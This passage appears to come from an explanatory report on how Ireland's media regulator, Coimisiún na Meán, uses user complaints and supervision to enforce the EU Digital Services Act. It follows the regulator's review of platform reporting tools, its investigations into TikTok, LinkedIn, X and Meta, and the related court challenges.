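The complaints team carries out the assessments and issues the written decision that section 201 requires for each complaint. The supervision team monitors the platforms by reading their risk assessments and audits, asking them for information and meeting them regularly. The investigations team runs the formal inquiry once there is reason to suspect a breach. Supervision and investigations sit in the same unit, but Coimisiún na Meán calls them "two distinct functions", presumably because the staff who persuade a company to comply should not also build the case against it.

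A single complaint is weak evidence about a platform. Someone who cannot find a reporting form may have an old version of the app or may have missed a menu. If sixty people in nine countries get stuck at the same menu, the likely cause is the design, which the regulator has to judge under Article 16.

Supervisors also use the number of complaints to help decide where to look. The Coimisiún focuses on the services that pose the greatest risks to users, and in 2024 it gathered information from users, campaign groups and other coordinators about where platforms might be falling short. It can act without complaints too, and that year its staff approached about 400 smaller services about basic duties such as having a contact point.

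The number of complaints probably matters more for choosing which platform to examine than for proving a fault. Supervisors can open the app and try the form themselves, and one complaint with good screenshots may help them more than fifty that only express anger.

### The 2024 review of reporting tools

In September 2024, for example, when one in three complaints concerned trouble reporting illegal content, the Coimisiún opened a review of platforms' reporting mechanisms. Information from the contact centre and complaints passed on by other European regulators helped prompt the review, according to the Law Society Gazette's *CnaM reviews platforms’ reporting mechanisms* (2024).

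The Coimisiún wrote to TikTok, X, YouTube, Meta, LinkedIn, Temu, Pinterest, Shein, Etsy, Dropbox, Hostelworld and Tumblr. Dropbox stores files and Hostelworld takes hostel bookings, so neither is likely to have drawn many complaints about illegal posts. The regulator therefore seems to have been checking compliance with a duty across the sector, not just at the companies people had complained about.

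The review covered the duty to have a reporting system under Article 16 and the duty under Article 12 to give users a contact point where they can reach the service directly and quickly, and not only through automated tools. By the end of 2024 the Coimisiún had sent 18 official requests for information about the two articles. The list has only 12 names, so either some companies received more than one request or the Coimisiún later wrote to others.

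The regulator planned to press the platforms to fix any problems, serve compliance notices where concerns remained, and open formal investigations if the notices did not work. On 2 December 2025, nearly 15 months after the review began, Coimisiún na Meán (2025) announced that several providers had made "significant changes" to their reporting tools after talking to it. Its staff were still assessing whether the changes worked, and it had asked several other providers for more information.

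These changes may be the most useful result of the review, since users got them without waiting for a court. But the Coimisiún did not name the providers or describe what they had changed, so someone who complained in 2024 about reporting a post on YouTube, for example, could not tell from the announcement whether YouTube had made changes.

### TikTok and LinkedIn

On the same day the Coimisiún opened formal investigations into TikTok and LinkedIn. It suspects the same three faults in both.

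The first is that the forms for reporting illegal content are hard to find or use, contrary to Article 16(1).

The second concerns anonymity. Under Article 16(2)(c), a reporting form normally asks for the person's name and email address, except for reports of child sexual abuse material. People who come across such material may fear being linked to it, and a compulsory name field could stop them reporting it. The Coimisiún suspects that TikTok and LinkedIn do not allow anonymous reports of this material.

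The third suspected fault is a "dark pattern", a design that steers or tricks people into a choice they did not mean to make, which Article 25 prohibits. Platforms usually let people report a post either as illegal or as a breach of the platform's own rules. The Coimisiún is concerned that people may believe they are reporting illegal content when they are really reporting a breach of the rules. The difference matters because a proper notice under Article 16 can legally establish that the platform knows about illegal content, and a platform that knows about such content and leaves it up risks liability for it. A report under the platform's own rules may not establish that knowledge.

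Few users would complain that the form had misled them, because they wouldn't know it had. Coimisiún na Meán says the concern arose during the review, and its account of how the two investigations began doesn't mention complaints. Complaints had, however, helped direct supervisors to the reporting tools, where they then found the problem.

The Coimisiún did not say whether it had first served compliance notices on either company, as its September 2024 plan would suggest. It could have served them over Article 16(1) and deceptive design. Perhaps it thought the suspected faults were too serious for a notice, since the fine for ignoring one is so small. Neither investigation covers Article 12, and the Coimisiún did not say what it had concluded about contact points.

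ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, has challenged the Coimisiún in the High Court. The court had heard that case but not ruled on it when Meta began a similar one in 2026, according to The Echo's *Facebook parent firm Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations*. The article mentions no challenge by LinkedIn.

### X and the single complaint

The investigation of X began three weeks earlier, on 12 November 2025, and concerns appeals under Article 20. The Coimisiún is looking into three questions:

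- whether people can appeal when they report a post for breaking X's terms of service and X leaves it up;
- whether X tells them the outcome of the report and that they have a right to appeal;
- whether the appeal system is easy to access and use.

Coimisiún na Meán (2025) announced that the investigation "arises from" concerns held by its supervision team, "supplemented by information provided by an NGO, HateAid and a user complaint". HateAid is a German organisation that supports people who face abuse online.

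The complaint added to concerns that supervisors already held, so the investigation cannot be attributed to one user. The Coimisiún did not say what was in the complaint, when it arrived or which country it came from. It also said that HateAid had provided information, which need not mean a formal complaint. Even so, a documented case of someone who tried to appeal and could not is useful evidence that the fault affects real people.

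The complaint may have been one of those at issue in X's other court case, over the referral of complaints to supervision, but this is a guess because the Coimisiún did not identify the complaint in its announcement. The referral and the investigation both concern X's appeal system, and the Coimisiún made the referral in October 2025, the same month one of its authorised decision-makers directed an officer to investigate X. However, the Kildare Nationalist described the referral as being for "possible future investigation", which sounds more like material for later use.

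### Who is the provider of X?

Judge Mary Rose Gearty paused the investigation in December 2025, soon after it began, and gave Elon Musk and X Holdings Corp., X's American parent company, permission to challenge it, The Irish Times reported. She separately allowed X Internet Unlimited Company, the Irish company, to bring its own challenge.

Musk and X Holdings argued that they had nothing to do with X's appeal system, and did not argue that it was lawful. The Coimisiún had addressed its notice to the "provider of X in the European Union" and sent it to all three parties. Musk and X Holdings said that the Irish company was the only provider, that the European Commission had designated it as the provider, and that the Coimisiún had to settle who the provider was before it started.

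Their barrister, Declan McGrath, told the court that the possible penalties could count as "criminal in character" and that this called for legal certainty from the outset. He also objected that his clients could not contest their inclusion until the investigation ended, according to Waterford News & Star's *Elon Musk and X take High Court action against Irish media watchdog*.

The DSA ties the maximum fine to the provider's worldwide turnover, so the maximum could be much larger if "provider" includes the parent company.

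The European Commission had already weakened the argument from designation on 5 December 2025, days before the High Court granted permission, when it published a decision in its own cases against X. Irish Legal News reports that the Commission found X Holdings could exercise "decisive control" over the Irish company, which it owned through subsidiaries, and that Musk exercised decisive influence over both. The Commission concluded that the provider of X in the EU consisted of the Irish company, X Holdings, X.AI Holdings Corp. and Musk himself.

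In November 2026, Judge Barry O'Donnell rejected the challenge by Musk and X Holdings, and the court lifted the stay. The investigation can now proceed after a delay of almost a year. O'Donnell pointed out that Musk and X Holdings could raise the same issues again at the end of the investigation if the outcome went against them. This partly answers McGrath's point about having no way to object, but his clients must still go through the investigation first.

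The judge meant his ruling to be a "form of lead judgment" that would allow shorter judgments in the other cases, according to The Irish Times' *High Court rejects Elon Musk’s ‘lead’ challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigation* (2026). Within three weeks, the High Court gave another judgment, refusing an application by an arm of X in a case where Musk was a notice party (someone affected by a case they did not bring). The Irish Times reported this on 7 December in *Elon Musk fails in second challenge against Irish media watchdog investigation protocols* (2026). The description matches the challenge by X Internet Unlimited Company.

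The Irish company had argued that the officer unlawfully changed the scope of the investigation and that the notice gave no details of the suspected breaches. The dispute over the term "provider" also came up here, and O’Loughlin (2026), in *Elon Musk fails in second challenge against Irish media watchdog*, reports that lawyers successfully argued that it could cover more than one legal entity and could not be "atomised".

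The two rulings leave the Coimisiún free to find out whether X broke Article 20.

### Meta's feeds

On 5 May 2026 the Coimisiún opened two investigations of Meta, one for Facebook and one for Instagram. Its concerns arose after reviews by the supervision team "and an assessment of complaints", according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026). Complaints therefore played a larger part than in the X case, where a complaint supplemented the supervisors' concerns rather than helping to prompt them.

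The Coimisiún's investigations into Meta concern users' choice of feed. A feed based on profiling learns from what a person likes, watches and lingers on. The European Commission enforces the duty to offer an alternative, in Article 38, but the Coimisiún can enforce Article 27(3), which requires platforms that offer a choice of feeds to let users switch easily. According to Irish Legal News' *Coimisiún na Meán begins investigations into Meta*, the Coimisiún is examining whether users can directly and easily access a control to select and change their feed, and whether the design manipulates them out of choosing the feed without profiling, which would breach Article 25(1).

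Meta disputes that it broke the DSA and points out that it announced a non-profiling option in 2023, according to the Irish Examiner's *Coimisiún na Meán launches investigations into Meta over ‘dark patterns’*. That option is a better answer to Article 38 than to the articles under investigation, because an option can exist and still be very hard to find.

Bits of Freedom, EDRi, GFF and Convocation Research + Design filed a joint complaint in April 2025 on behalf of an Irish user of Facebook and Instagram, as Article 53 allows. In EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026), the four organisations say that the reference to complaints means theirs.

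The groups are probably right that the joint complaint counted, but it may not have been the only one that did. The Coimisiún referred to "complaints" in the plural without naming any, and Carolan (2026), in *Ireland Moves Deeper into DSA Oversight with New Meta Dark Patterns Probe*, likewise describes an investigation that builds on complaints the regulator had compiled. If the joint complaint was a major reason for the investigation, a single user with expert help achieved what would otherwise take many users. The investigation still took about a year to open, and the groups called for a fast resolution.

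A fast resolution looks unlikely. Meta Platforms Inc., the American parent company, got permission from Gearty to challenge both investigations and wants the court to halt them. It has the same barrister as Musk and X Holdings and relies partly on the same argument, in its case that its Irish subsidiary is the sole provider of Facebook and Instagram in the EU. The cases were due back in court in October 2026, before the rulings on X. Those rulings make the argument considerably harder to win. Meta could reply that the European Commission's findings about who controls X don't apply to Meta, and it may have other grounds.

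### Meta's commitments to the European Commission

The Coimisiún contacted Meta and other companies in the 2024 review, but Meta was not among those it investigated over their reporting tools. This is probably because the European Commission was already investigating Meta on that subject, which ruled out a parallel Irish case.

In preliminary findings published in October 2025, the European Commission identified unnecessary steps in Meta's reporting forms and dark patterns that might confuse or dissuade users. It also found that people appealing against a decision on Facebook or Instagram did not appear to be able to explain their case or attach evidence. The Coimisiún cooperated in this work, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. It could have passed on users' complaints, but the law firm's account does not establish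 whether they played any part.

On 30 November 2026 the European Commission accepted Meta's commitments to provide easily accessible systems for reporting content and for appeals, and made them legally binding. Meta has until about the end of March 2027, four months, to implement them, and the Commission will monitor its compliance, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

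The suspected faults overlap heavily with those that the Coimisiún is investigating at TikTok, LinkedIn and X. The European Commission took 13 months to get from preliminary findings to binding commitments. These commitments change the product sooner, but without a final ruling on whether the company broke the law. That seems a good trade for someone who just wants a form that works. The Coimisiún could also end its own investigations through commitment agreements, but only with companies that are willing to settle.
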